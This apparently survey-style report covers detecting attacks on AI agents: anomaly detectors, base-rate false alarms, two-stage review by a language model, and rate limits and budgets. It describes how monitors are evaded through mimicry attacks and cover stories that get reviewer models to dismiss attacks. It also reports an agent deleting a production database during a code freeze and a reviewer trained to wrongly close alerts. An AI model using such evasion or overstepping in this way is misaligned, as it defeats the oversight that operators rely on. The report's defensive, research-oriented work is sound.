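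ATBench, the second dataset, was harder. The best AUROC was 0.784, from a random forest that caught 61% of attacked sessions and flagged 21% of harmless ones. Its sessions typically have only two or three tool calls, so each provides less evidence. ATBench also has 2,084 different tools, compared with 34 in RAS-Eval, so most appear too rarely for a classifier to learn their normal use.

These detectors learn from labelled attacks as well as normal sessions, so they are not baselines in the sense used so far. Zavrak also tried training a network on benign sessions first and then refining it with labels, but this gave no reliable advantage. With 10% of the RAS-Eval labels, the AUROC was 0.686 with the initial benign training and 0.800 without it. A company that has recorded only its agent's normal behaviour therefore can't expect to reach an AUROC of 0.975 by adding embeddings to its baseline.

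The high RAS-Eval scores may also partly reflect which model produced the text. The benign sessions came from eight models, but every attack targeted a single model, glm-4-flash. A classifier could learn to recognise that model's style instead of signs of an attack. Zavrak found that metadata did not identify the model, but could not rule out that the content did.

### When the test resembles the training data

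A detector can also do well in a test by memorizing tasks. If most training sessions for a task contain attacks, the classifier may learn to flag the tools that the task requires. It will then seem to detect attacks in any test that includes the same task. This is a form of data leakage, in which information that helps in the test would not be available in real use.

Zavrak measured the effect by dividing the RAS-Eval sessions in two ways. A random division put sessions from the same task in both the training and the test data, while a stricter one put all of a task's sessions in one or the other. With metadata, the AUROC fell from 0.898 under the random division to 0.640 under the stricter one. With content, it fell from 0.992 to 0.891. The main RAS-Eval figures given earlier all use the stricter division. ATBench has no shared tasks, so its figures come from a random division.

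Even a company whose agent repeats the same tasks every day would need recorded attacks on each of those tasks to benefit from leakage, and few companies have them.

New tools cause a similar problem. Abbasi and colleagues tested detectors on sessions that included tools absent from the training data. Once fewer than about half of the calls used familiar tools, the ranking of the detectors reversed. Those that relied on tool names, including a recurrent network that read the sequence of calls, had not learned how to handle unknown tools. Hiding some tool names at random during training largely solved this. A detector chosen for its performance on today's tools could therefore be the worse choice after an upgrade.

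When Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on AgentDrift and tested them on AgentDojo, those that read arguments and results did no better than guessing, like the simple session features described earlier. No AUROC was above 0.52. One of these methods reached 0.996 when both trained and tested on AgentDojo, where the attacks contained fixed phrases that made them easy to recognise.

AlignmentCheck, a published monitor that was trained on neither benchmark, reached 0.930 on AgentDojo. It uses a language model to judge whether each action serves a goal the user did not set. It compares actions with the user's request instead of with past sessions, so it needs no baseline and depends less on familiar tools. It reads tool names and arguments but not results, so an attacker's text in a result never reaches it directly.

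### Harm through ordinary-looking actions

Most of these tests used attackers who made no effort to avoid detection. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors for agent traces and found that only one tested attackers who adapt. The results therefore show how well detectors catch attacks that were not designed to evade them.

*Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wagner and Soto, 2002) makes the classic argument that this is not enough. It notes that attackers change their behaviour once a defence becomes common. A monitor's method is unlikely to stay secret, and attackers can easily estimate the normal behaviour of standard software from other copies of it. An attacker who can do harm while staying within an anomaly detector's baseline will not trigger an alarm. Wagner and Soto called this a mimicry attack and confirmed in an experiment that one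 could get past pH, a monitor based on the work of Forrest and colleagues.

They also observed that almost all monitors of this kind ignored the arguments of system calls. Such a monitor cannot distinguish opening a harmless file from opening the file that stores passwords. The stolen sales report is an example of the same problem with an agent.

Adding content helps less when the attacker changes very little of it. In one of Zavrak's test runs, the content-based GraphSAGE detector caught 87% of attacks that altered both arguments and results, 82% of those that altered only results, and 37% (21 of 57 sessions) of those that altered only an argument. With so few cases, the true figure for argument-only attacks could be anywhere from about a quarter to a half, but the drop is large. Replacing one file path or identifier with another barely changes the embedding, even if the consequences are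 completely different.

The argument about mimicry applies less directly to AI agents. Wagner and Soto assumed the attacker controlled the program and could choose each system call. Someone who plants instructions in a web page usually has less control, because the agent's model still selects which calls to make. A company's baseline for its own agent may also be harder to guess than the normal behaviour of a widely used Unix program.

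However, an agent's ordinary tools can do more damage than a single system call, which usually does very little. One routine email from the support agent can disclose a customer's personal details, so an attacker may need only one normal-looking action instead of a long, disguised sequence.

A more detailed baseline leaves less room for this. *Extended Abstract* (2018) makes the point about ordinary programs, monitoring both their system calls and the branches they take in their code. It accepts that in theory no model of behaviour is immune to imitation, but argues that finer detail makes imitation much harder in practice. Finer detail also produces more false alarms, as Forrest and colleagues warned.

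For agents, the most useful detail to check is often a relationship between fields, not a general measure of meaning. The support agent's operator could check that every email goes to the customer named on the ticket. This check would catch a wrong address even if its embedding looked ordinary, and it would let harmless emails to new customers pass. The operator needs to know which relationships matter, and to take the customer's address from the ticket system instead of from anything the agent writes.

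Some harm would remain even then. Wagner and Soto noted that a compromised program can produce wrong results without making any unusual calls. A hijacked support agent could send the right customer a polite reply with false advice about a refund. The tools, their order and the recipient would all be normal, so an operator would have to check the advice against the shop's refund policy to find the problem.

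## False alarms and the second look at flagged sessions

Every false alarm takes a reviewer's time, and because attacks are rare, false alarms can outnumber true ones many times over. Some monitoring systems therefore have a language model read each flagged session before a person does. In a large simulation, this step removed most false alarms but also dismissed 31% to 44% of the attacks the detectors had caught.

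### Why most alarms are false

Let *b* be the share of sessions that are bad, *R* the detector's recall and *F* its false positive rate. Out of all sessions, the detector correctly flags a share *bR* and wrongly flags a share (1 − *b*)*F*. Precision is therefore:

precision = *bR*/[*bR* + (1 − *b*)*F*]

Suppose a company's agents run 10,000 sessions a day, 10 of which are attacks. Its detector performs as well as Zavrak's XGBoost classifier did on RAS-Eval, with a recall of 0.927 and a false positive rate of 0.071. It catches about 9 of the 10 attacks but flags about 709 of the 9,990 harmless sessions, so its precision, the share of flagged sessions that are attacks, is 1.3%. On RAS-Eval, where 86% of the sessions are attacks, precision is about 99%. If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, the company spends 118 hours a day checking false ones, which is enough work for about 15 people.

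The same calculation is simpler in odds. Before any alarm, the odds that a session is an attack are 10 to 9,990, or 1 to 999. An alarm multiplies those odds by *R*/*F*, which is about 13 here, so they become about 13 to 999. Catching every attack would raise precision only to 1.4%, while halving the false positive rate would raise it to 2.5%.

The company would need a false positive rate of about 0.1% to get down to ten false alarms a day. About half of its alarms would then be real if recall stayed at 0.927, but a stricter threshold would also miss more attacks. RAS-Eval is too small to show how many more, since a single false alarm among its 605 harmless sessions is a rate of 0.17%.

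Axelsson (1999) brought this argument into computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging a positive test without considering how rare the condition is. Axelsson gives the example of a 99% accurate medical test for a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

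Axelsson then imagined a small computer network that records a million log entries a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten entries. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 100 false alarms a day, no more than 2% of alarms could be real. He expected that a security officer would then soon learn to ignore every alarm, even with time to check them all. The required rate depends on the number of intrusions, which he acknowledged was an assumption. The company in the example can accept a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 because attacks make up a much larger share of its sessions.

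### Alert budgets and multiple tests

An alert budget is the number of false alarms reviewers can handle each day. It depends on the number of reviewers, while the number of false alarms grows with the number of agents and the number of tests on each one.

Suppose the support agent's operator runs twenty independent tests on every session, each with a false positive rate of 0.1%. The chance that at least one test flags a harmless session is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%. At 288 sessions a day, one agent would produce about 5.7 false alarms a day. A company with 35 such agents, which together run about 10,000 sessions a day, would get about 200 a day. Real tests often flag the same sessions, which lowers the total somewhat.

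A limit of ten false alarms a day across all 35 agents would allow each test to wrongly flag only about 1 session in 20,000. One support agent takes 69 days to run that many sessions, so its own history is too short to set such a threshold reliably. An alternative is to combine the weak signals into one score instead of treating every unusual value as an alarm.

### Combining weak signals

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) provides the most detailed comparison of ways to do this. The study simulates the logs of a large technology company, based on Google's public descriptions of its systems. The simulated company has 200 people, 343 devices and 23 services, which produce about 415,000 log events a day. Canale added 26 types of attack, such as using a stolen login to reach production systems, and harmless activity that resembles them, such as nightly backups.

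The main comparison used ten simulated worlds, each lasting 36 hours, with the first 12 hours reserved for learning. Canale measured each method at its own alarm threshold and also measured how many attacks each method could detect before false alarms exceeded ten a day.

| Method | Attacks found at its own threshold | False alarms a day at that threshold | Attacks found within ten false alarms a day |
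|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed signatures of known attacks | 73% | 4,640 | 0% |
| Baselines for each person, device or service | 56% | 317 | 7% |
| Isolation Forest | 36% | 270 | 3% |
| Graph fusion, untuned | 76% | 688 | 18% |
| Tuned correlation rules | 60% | 62 | 52% |
| Tuned fusion without the graph | 63% | 11 | 63% |
| Tuned graph fusion | 71% | 19 | 71% |

The baselines flagged anything new or far from the usual volume. They found more than half of the attacks, but so many harmless events scored just as high that only 7% of attacks were detectable within the budget. Reporting recall without the number of false alarms would have hidden this.

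The fusion methods give each person, device or service a running risk score, *r*. Each new signal updates it:

*r* becomes 1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *w*)

A signal's weight is its score divided by 1 + *f*/10, where *f* is how many times a day its rule fires. A signal with a score of 0.8 has a weight of 0.67 if its rule fires twice a day, but only 0.08 if it fires 90 times. Two signals with a weight of 0.5 each raise the risk from 0 to 0.5 and then to 0.75, which is above the alarm threshold of 0.7. The risk halves every six hours, so signals count less over time.

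Weighting signals by rarity helped find many more attacks. With at most ten false alarms a day, simply adding up the signals found 2% of attacks, while the formula above found 10% with a weaker adjustment for rarity and 49% with the full one. The tuned versions also learn which rules regularly fire for particular people or machines during harmless work, and ignore those combinations.

Graph fusion adds links between people, devices and services that appear in the same events. Each signal passes 40% of its weight to its neighbours, except through anything with more than 150 links. This helps when an attack leaves one small trace on a laptop and another on a server. Within the budget, the links raised recall from 62% to 81% for attacks that crossed several layers of the company's systems, but only from 63% to 66% for the rest.

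None of the subjects were AI agents. A similar method could link an agent to its user, its sub-agents and the services it calls if the log records those relationships, but the study does not test this. Conditions in the simulation are also ideal for the detectors, because every system keeps a log and every event carries the identifiers needed to link it to others.

Several results suggest that live performance would be worse. When Canale fixed the thresholds on three worlds and tested them on seven others, the tuned fusion methods kept almost all their recall but exceeded ten false alarms a day in two to four of the seven. With ten times as many people and ten times the traffic, the share of attacks that another tuned fusion method found within the budget fell from 62% to 32%. Tuned graph fusion found 97% of the attack types that existed when its rules were tuned but only 30% of those added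 later.

Results were much weaker on real logs. On login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which cover 58 days and include known red-team attacks, the baselines produced 32,000 novelty signals a day because people constantly logged in to machines for the first time. Even when allowed 100 false alarms a day, only one method found any of the attacks, with a single alert covering 19 of 169 cases. On detailed activity records from a computer in a US defence research programme, graph fusion detected all three labelled attacks, but with 109 false alarms a day, and no method detected any of them when limited to ten false alarms a day.

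### A language model that cleared nothing

Another option is to have a language model read every trace and judge whether it is an attack. Del Rosario (2026) tried this in *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*, taking a small model already trained on security material and training it further on 80,851 examples, including 35,026 synthetic agent traces written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model was meant to recognise attacks whose steps look harmless individually, such as one agent querying a database, another compressing the result and a third uploading it.

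Zavrak cites this study for a false positive rate of 66.7%. The figure is correct, but it comes from 15 harmless traces, 10 of which the model flagged as malicious. With so few traces, the true rate could be from about 38% to 88%. Zavrak's comparison of earlier work also lists the detector as XGBoost or a random forest, but it was a fine-tuned language model.

The full result is worse than the cited figure suggests. The model could answer benign, suspicious or malicious, and it called the other five harmless traces suspicious, so it cleared none of the 15. It called 9 of the 15 attacks malicious and the other 6 suspicious. If "suspicious" and "malicious" both count as alarms, it flagged every trace and did not distinguish attacks from harmless activity. If only "malicious" counts, its recall is 60%, and in the example with 10,000 sessions it would raise about 6 true alarms and 6,660 false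 ones a day.

Del Rosario attributes this to the training data, an estimated 90% of which concerned attacks. The model seems to have learned that almost any sequence of several steps is suspicious. When a workflow queried a database, made a PDF and emailed the report, the model described it as data theft. It did much better on security questions than at judging traces, answering 74% of 70 multiple-choice questions correctly.

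The model still cleared none of the traces when given a more careful prompt. The prompt described most company workflows as harmless, listed signs of harmless and malicious activity, and included an example of each. The harmless example had the same three steps as the report that the model had wrongly flagged as theft. Del Rosario concludes that prompting cannot correct this kind of bias, but one alternative prompt, one model and 30 traces are too little evidence to establish that. He proposes retraining on equal numbers of harmless and malicious traces, with a target false positive rate of 30% to 50%. Even a 30% rate would mean about 3,000 false alarms a day in the earlier example.

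### Two-stage screening

In two-stage screening, a test that takes little compute picks out unusual sessions, and a language model reads only those. A false alarm reaches a person only if both stages wrongly flag the same session, so the first test can use a low threshold that catches more attacks.

The combined recall is the screening test's recall multiplied by the share of caught attacks that the reviewer keeps. The combined false positive rate is the screening test's false positive rate multiplied by the share of false alarms that the reviewer keeps. In the example with 10,000 sessions, the screening test flags about 719, so the reviewer, a language model, reads about 7% of the total. It would have to remove 98.6% of the 709 false alarms to meet a budget of ten a day.

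The model cannot recover an attack that the screening test missed, such as a reply to a wrong address that leaves every count normal.

Google's Agent Anomaly Detection uses this design. It was in private preview in September 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior*. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) list no wider release between 30 September and 23 November.

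Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes three layers. Statistical tests and small machine-learning models scan all sessions for outliers. A language model then examines the flagged sessions and gives a verdict with an explanation. A third layer analyses individual tool calls and their arguments where necessary. The default detectors cover four of OWASP's ten agent risks, as well as excessive use of computing resources.

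Help Net Security describes an example in which a user asks an inventory agent for 100 items at a time until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. No call fails or breaks an explicit rule. The statistical layer flags the number of repeated calls, and the language model classifies them as systematic copying. The system reports a critical finding with a probability of 95%, and its recommendations include a rate limit on the tool.

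The example also shows why the second stage is difficult. A stocktaker and a competitor might make exactly the same calls, and the description omits whether this user was entitled to the whole catalogue. There is also no published evidence that 95% of such findings are correct. Canale used the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, to check the confidence that two Gemini models stated in their verdicts. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. The two models scored 0.25 and 0.18, so one did no better than always answering 50%.

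Google's system works only with agents that run on Google's platform and use its development kit. Their logs must include the text of prompts and responses, so a company that keeps only metadata can't use it. The analysis runs outside the agent's live path, which avoids delays, but an action may be complete before the system flags it. Google Cloud claims comprehensive threat detection but gives no figures for recall, precision or false positive rate. A Google engineer told Help Net Security that users will be able to write their own detectors and test them on past traffic. That would let a company estimate its daily false alarms before switching a detector on.

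Snowflake, a data company, has built a similar system called Dangerous Agent Activity Detection. The company plans to offer it through its Cortex AI Gateway, which SiliconANGLE's *Snowflake debuts Cortex AI Gateway to govern and monitor enterprise AI agents* (2026) describes as a central control layer for agents. A lightweight model, rather than a set of statistical tests, screens the sessions. A more capable model then reviews the flagged sessions with added context, such as the user's role and permissions. The system looks for agents that exceed their task and users who misuse agents, rather than comparing each agent with its own past behaviour.

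All the performance figures come from Snowflake itself. In a trial with about 12,000 sessions from engineering staff, the system flagged three people, though Snowflake does not report how many took part. One case was a real problem, in which an agent had shut down a process for every user of a shared workspace. The other two were ordinary software development that looked like network scanning.

A separate trial covered about 6,000 sessions from staff who test the company's security. The system initially found risky activity by all of them, but raised no alerts after taking their authorisation into account. This supports the company's view that context helps to prevent false alarms. The trial does not measure recall, because no session should have raised an alert.

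Snowflake also reports that it now processes about 18,000 of its own agents' sessions a day and flags fewer than 0.2% of them, or about 36 at most. It does not report how many of those flags are correct, or whether the 0.2% refers to the first or the second stage. In its evaluation, three other models reviewed every trace, including those the system had passed as harmless, and people checked the cases where the models disagreed. Such a review could reveal missed attacks, but Snowflake published no results from it.

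### The attacks that the reviewer dismisses

When nearly all alarms are false, accuracy is a misleading measure of a reviewer. In the example with 10,000 sessions, a model that dismissed every flagged session would be right 98.7% of the time but would miss every attack. Canale therefore counted the attacks that the detectors had found but for which the model dismissed every alert.

This test used a two-day simulation with 39 detected attacks. For each alert, the model received up to 25 of the events behind it and information about the people and machines involved. The model could then close the alert or leave it for a person.

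| Reviewer | False alarms a day | Detected attacks lost, out of 39 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.7 | 17 |
| Flash-Lite, with limits on what it may close | 7.3 | 11 |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 12 |
| Gemini 4, with a bypass for rare, severe signals | 2.0 | 9 |
| Gemini 4 as an agent that investigates with tools | 9.3 | 9 |

Without any limits, both models removed at least 90% of the false alarms, but they also removed 31% to 44% of the detected attacks. If a reviewer performed equally well in the example with 10,000 sessions, it would leave about 71 false alarms and five or six true ones a day. Precision would rise from 1.3% to about 7% or 8%, but people would still see seven times as many false alarms as the budget allows, and they would not see three or four attacks that the detector had caught. These estimates are rough because they combine results from two very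 different tests.

The models cost between 0.08 and 0.9 cents per alert, so cost is not the main obstacle. At the higher price, reviewing 719 flagged sessions would cost about $6.50 a day and reviewing all 10,000 about $90, although long agent traces would cost more. Speed matters more if an action has to wait for the verdict, because Gemini 4 took about six seconds per alert.

An attacker may also write some of the text that the reviewer reads. In Canale's tests, direct instructions such as "classify as benign" rarely worked, but plausible cover stories did. One successful text described a debugging program as authorised for an urgent repair. In a test where the attacker saw each verdict and could try again, Flash-Lite dismissed 19 of 46 attacks before the attacker added any text. The attacker then got 56% of the others dismissed within eight attempts. Gemini 4 was harder to fool. It dismissed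 4 of 28 attacks without added text and 17% of the rest after one attempt, and the next three attempts got no more dismissed. The same risk applies to AI agents, because a hijacked agent can write a reassuring purpose into its own tool calls.

Training a reviewer can make it wrongly close more alerts if the rewards favour closing them. Canale trained a small model with reinforcement learning, giving it 1 point for closing a false alarm and 0.5 for sending an attack to a person. It lost 1 point for closing an attack and got nothing for sending on a false alarm. If an alert has probability *p* of being an attack, closing it scores 1 − 2*p* on average and sending it on scores 0.5*p*. Closing scores higher whenever *p* is below 0.4, so the best strategy is to close even an alert with a one in three chance of being an attack. In all six training runs, the share of alerts about unfamiliar attacks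 that the model wrongly closed rose, from 36% before training to between 43% and 86% after. Canale suggests that the reward may be the cause but does not prove it.

Fixed rules on which alerts the model could close reduced the losses. In the simplest version, the model could close an alert only if it stated a confidence of at least 0.9 and the risk score was below 0.9. This cut Flash-Lite's losses from 17 attacks to 11 but added 4.6 false alarms a day.

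Canale's recommended system also uses tuned graph fusion to produce alerts, and sends rare, severe signals and all high-risk alerts straight to people. Across three simulated worlds, it detected 127 of 209 attacks, 102 of which reached people regardless of the model's decision. Gemini 4 dismissed none of the other 25 and reduced false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. On three new worlds, generated after the design was final, it dismissed four attacks.

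The rules on closing alerts explain only part of the improvement. When Canale removed them from the full system, the system lost about four more attacks over the three original worlds. Better detection before the review had a larger effect. On one world, the system using Gemini 4 kept 37% of all attacks with alerts from simpler fusion and 67% with alerts from tuned graph fusion, at the same number of false alarms. Graph fusion usually raises several alerts for each attack, so a person may still see one after the model has wrongly closed another.

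An attack through an AI agent may not allow that second chance. The theft of the sales report takes one email and might produce only one alert, so one wrong verdict would hide it. For such an agent, the operator could bar the model from closing any alert about company data going to a new outside address.

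## How rate limits and budgets bound the damage

Because a rate limit does not depend on detecting an attack, an operator can work out in advance the most an agent could do before anyone notices a problem.

### The token bucket and other limiters

A token bucket has two settings, a capacity *b* and a refill rate *r*. Suppose the support agent's operator gives its record-reading tool a capacity of 20 permits and a refill rate of 2 a minute. The gateway stores the number of permits left after the last read and the time of that read. When the agent asks for another record, the gateway takes three steps:

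1. It multiplies the time since the last read by *r* and adds the result to the stored permits.
2. If the total is above *b*, it lowers the total to *b*.
3. If at least one permit is available, it subtracts one and lets the read through. Otherwise it refuses the read or holds it until a permit arrives.

If the bucket holds 3 permits at 14:00 and the next read comes at 14:04, the gateway adds 8 permits, at two per minute, uses one for the read and stores the remaining 10. After an idle hour the total would be 123, but the bucket holds at most 20, so an agent cannot save up permits during quiet periods for one huge burst.

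A fixed window is simpler. The gateway counts reads in each clock hour, refuses any above 120, and starts again from zero on the hour. An attacker can exploit the reset by making 120 reads just before 14:00 and 120 just after. A sliding window prevents this by counting the reads in the 60 minutes before each new request, but the gateway must store the time of every recent read. An approximation that needs less storage adds part of the previous hour's count to the current hour's. At 14:20, with 30 reads since 14:00 and 90 in the hour before, the estimate is 30 + 90 × 40/60, or 90.

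A concurrency cap limits how many actions can run at once. It helps against an agent that starts dozens of sub-agents or long jobs, but it hardly slows quick actions. A cumulative budget sets a total for a whole task and never refills.

The table shows the most reads each limit would allow. The first three have the same long-run average of 2 a minute.

| Limit | In any minute | In any hour | In any 24 hours |
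|---|---|---|---|
| Token bucket, 20 permits and 2 a minute | 22 | 140 | 2,900 |
| Fixed window, 120 per clock hour | 240 | 240 | 3,000 |
| Sliding window, 120 in the last hour | 120 | 120 | 2,880 |
| One read at a time, 0.2 seconds each | 300 | 18,000 | 432,000 |
| Cumulative budget, 25 for one session | 25 | 25 | 25 |

### The bound and its price

The token bucket figures follow from a short argument. The bucket starts with at most *b* permits and gains at most *rt* in time *t*. Each action spends one permit, and the balance cannot fall below zero. Therefore:

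actions in time *t* ≤ *b* + *rt*

In ten minutes, the support agent can read at most 20 + 2 × 10 = 40 records. Without a limit, a hijacked agent that reads five records a second would read 3,000 in that time. The bound holds whatever method the attacker uses, provided that every read passes through the gateway and returns only one record. Stopping the agent quickly still matters, because it could read 140 records in an hour.

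A limit can also stop legitimate work. The support agent normally reads 8 records every five minutes, or 1.6 a minute, which the refill covers. But a run of complaints that need 14 reads each uses 2.8 permits a minute, so the bucket loses 0.8 a minute and is empty after 25 minutes. If the agent makes all 14 reads at the start of each session, it runs short by the third session, ten minutes in, when the bucket holds only 12 permits.

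An attacker could cause the same stoppage on purpose by making the agent waste its permits, so a limit meant to restrict theft can be used to interrupt the service.

### What to count

A limit works only if it restricts the quantity that causes the harm. In *Step-Zero Attack* (2026), agents unpacked archives that contained far more data than their labels indicated. The default time limits on commands did not stop any of 35 such cases, because the disk filled before the limits were reached. A limit on disk space would have addressed the problem directly.

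*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that manage computer networks, proposes separate budgets for tool calls, text tokens, time and the risk of a harmful change. For each of the first three, usage is a simple sum. If the calls in a task use *c*₁ to *c*ₙ of a budget, the agent may continue only while *c*₁ + … + *c*ₙ stays within that budget.

Calls are the easiest to count, but one call can return many records, so the operator may prefer to require one permit per record. An export of 4,000 records would then always be blocked, because the bucket holds at most 20 permits. If the number of records is known only from the result, the gateway has to check the result before the agent receives it.

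Model providers charge for text in units called tokens. An agent usually sends the whole conversation to the model again at every step, so the cost grows faster than the number of steps. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, 12 steps use 78,000 input tokens and 24 steps use 300,000. Counting only calls, as a call cap does, would therefore greatly underestimate the cost of a long session.

A budget set in money can cover both cheap and expensive models, but the exact price of a call is known only afterwards. The gateway can reserve the highest likely price before the call and return what is left. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) found that a cautious estimate reserved four to six times the actual cost, so an agent could hit its budget with most of the money unspent. An almost exact estimate added one to two seconds to each call. Neither method reliably limits spending on models with hidden reasoning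 that is billed, because the provider's cap on output may not cover that reasoning.

Irreversible actions need their own count, because a count of all calls treats ten deletions the same as ten searches, even though only the deletions may be impossible to undo. An operator might allow the support agent hundreds of searches an hour and no deletions.

### Why the limit has to be outside the agent

An operator could tell the agent not to read more than 40 records, but Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, call such an instruction a request, not a control. They say it can fail because a model's choices vary from run to run, the instruction may drop out of the limited amount of text the model can read, or an attacker's text may override it. A gateway that checks every call avoids all three problems because it blocks the request for a 41st record even if the agent is compromised.

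Telling the agent how much budget it has left can still be useful, since it may then plan its work to use less. *Agent Contracts* (2026) uses these reminders but treats them as best-effort, with a separate enforcement mechanism that halts the agent.

A written limit can look like an enforced one. *Bounded Loops* (2026) cites a case from July 2025 in which an agent deleted a production database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. The agent had acknowledged the instruction, but nothing in the system enforced it. *Bounded Loops* also reports a defect in its own software that no outside inspection would have revealed. Asking which test fails if someone deletes the enforcement would have exposed it. The support agent's operator can run an equivalent test by requesting 21 records in quick succession and checking that the gateway refuses the last one.

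### Choosing the numbers

Capacity controls the size of a burst, and the refill rate controls the long-run total. Tripling the support agent's capacity to 60 would let it handle busy sessions for 75 minutes instead of 25, but would also let an attacker read 80 records in ten minutes instead of 40. Raising the refill rate to 3 a minute instead would cover busy sessions indefinitely, but would increase the most an attacker could read in a day from 2,900 records to 4,340.

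An operator can test the options by replaying past sessions through a simulated bucket and counting how often legitimate work would have been delayed. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) did this with caps on text tokens for agents attempting cybersecurity tasks. For each simulated cap, it counted a task as successful only if the agent had originally completed it within that cap. Success rose much more slowly once the cap passed about 150,000 tokens. The method assumes that the agent would have worked the same way under a real cap.

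Limits can also start from percentiles of past behaviour. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) sets caps on tool calls, data-changing actions and text tokens at the 95th percentile of harmless runs of similar tasks. Using the 80th percentile or the maximum instead changed the share of successful attacks by less than one percentage point. Other controls in the system had already stopped most of the attacks, so the choice could matter more elsewhere.

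Noumi and colleagues derive a formula for tools that usually finish quickly but occasionally run almost forever. One of their own security scans, which normally took less than an hour, ran for six because a tool kept investigating a single parameter. They assume that the running time follows a Pareto distribution, in which very long runs are more common when a number *α* is smaller. When a run has lasted *β* minutes, the chance that it finishes in the next minute is then roughly *α*/*β*. If a finished run is worth *v* and each minute costs *c*, waiting is worthwhile as long as *vα*/*β* is greater than *c*. The best cap is therefore:

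*β* = *αv*/*c*

If a finished run is worth 60 minutes of running time and *α* is 0.5, the best cap is 30 minutes. The formula is a prediction from the model, and Noumi and colleagues did not test it on measured running times.

A cap on each call doesn't limit the total, since 100 calls of 30 minutes take 50 hours. Noumi and colleagues therefore add a 60-minute limit on the combined time of all tools in a session. They also recommend reserving 5% to 10% of a session's budget so that an agent that runs out can still report what it left unfinished. Otherwise, a reader may mistake a partial scan for a clean result.

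### Harm from a single action

A rate limit has to allow at least one action, and one may be enough to cause harm. *Silent Egress* (2026) tested attacks that make an agent leak private information through a web request. When the attack sent all the information in one request, the leak rate at the first request was 96.7%. A limit of one request an hour would have prevented almost none of these leaks. When the attack split the information across several requests, the leak rate at the first request was 26.3%, partly because the agent often failed to follow the more complicated instructions. A cap on the size of each request might make theft less reliable, but the experiment did not test this.

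The usual reply is to require a person's approval for high-impact actions, such as deleting a database, making a large payment or sending customer data to a new address. This works only if such actions are rare enough for the person to consider each one properly. The support agent's operator could require approval for every export, since the agent normally makes none, but not for all 288 of its daily emails.

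*Bounded Agents* (2026) suggests another way to handle severe actions. The operator gives each resource a damage score from 0 to 1, and an agent can use the resource only if the score fits within the agent's remaining damage budget. With a budget of 0.5, an agent could use several resources with a score of 0.1 but never one with a score of 0.9. A resource would still be exposed if the operator scored it too low.

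### The patient attacker

An attacker who stays below the refill rate never empties the bucket. Over a day, the support agent's limit allows 20 + 2 × 1,440 = 2,900 reads. Its ordinary work uses about 2,304 of these, so an attacker could add nearly 600 without interrupting the service.

A cumulative budget helps because waiting doesn't replenish it. If the operator allows 25 reads per ticket and the agent can't open new tickets to get more, a hijacked session can read at most 25 records, even if it lasts all day. But if a malicious help article hijacks every session, the 288 daily budgets add up to 7,200 reads and the token bucket is again the tighter limit, so it makes sense to use both.

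An operator can also set a much smaller budget for suspicious actions. The support agent might get 25 reads per ticket but only three for customers other than the one named on it. That would greatly reduce how much a patient attacker could read without affecting most legitimate sessions.

### Many identities

An attacker who controls ten support agents, each with its own bucket, has ten times the limit and could read 400 records in ten minutes instead of 40. The same problem arises if an agent can start sub-agents that each receive a new allowance.

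The operator can also add limits for each owner and each resource. Suppose the ten agents normally make 16 reads a minute in total. A shared bucket on the customer database with 50 permits and a refill rate of 20 a minute would cover that work and limit an attacker to at most 250 reads in ten minutes. Each read would need one permit from the agent's own bucket and one from the shared bucket, so that a single runaway agent could not use up everyone's permits.

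*Bounded Agents* makes a sub-agent inherit the amount its parent has already spent, so delegating work does not create a fresh budget. Its proof covers a chain in which each agent starts the next. If one parent starts five sub-agents at the same time, they also need a shared counter, or each could spend the same remaining budget.

Even a shared counter can let sub-agents overspend. Suppose $1 remains and two sub-agents are each about to make an 80-cent call. If both check the balance before either subtracts its cost, both calls go through. Khan reproduced this fault with sub-agents working in parallel, and they exceeded the budget in all 30 runs. When a lock made each sub-agent finish checking and subtracting before the next could begin, none of 30 runs exceeded the budget. The fault also appears in 11 entries in his catalogue of real budget problems.

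### Bounded Autonomy

*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) contains the most complete test of budgets for agents. It concerns attackers who want to waste a company's money by making its agent process too much text. The attackers control what tools return to the agent, but not the agent's software or its budget.

Chen and colleagues tested three attacks. One adds 128 KiB of useless text to the conversation up to four times, and the agent must process that text again at each later step. Another inflates a single tool result by up to 512 KiB. The third returns up to four false timeout errors with instructions to retry, without running the tool.

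In the defended system, trusted software called the Host divides each task into a fixed set of subtasks. It checks the company's own records to see whether a subtask is complete, instead of relying on the agent's report. It then passes only a short summary to the next subtask so that old text does not accumulate.

Each subtask gets one budget of text tokens, and the agent cannot renew it by retrying, restarting or renaming the subtask. Chen and colleagues set the budgets from harmless runs. For each subtask in those runs, they calculated the budget the agent needed to make every call, including a reserve for the longest reply the model was allowed to write. Suppose the first call uses 5,000 text tokens and the second must reserve 24,000 but uses only 8,000. The agent uses 13,000 in total but needs a budget of 29,000 to start the second call.

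The method sets a reference figure for the starting budget by taking the largest need in each training task and then the 95th percentile across tasks. To check whether this is high enough, it repeatedly sets the figure using four fifths of the tasks and measures how far the remaining fifth exceeds it. It then raises the figure accordingly and adds a 2% margin. If the first call of a new subtask needs a larger reservation than the reference figure, the budget starts from that reservation instead. The method makes interruptions of harmless work less likely but doesn't guarantee a particular interruption rate.

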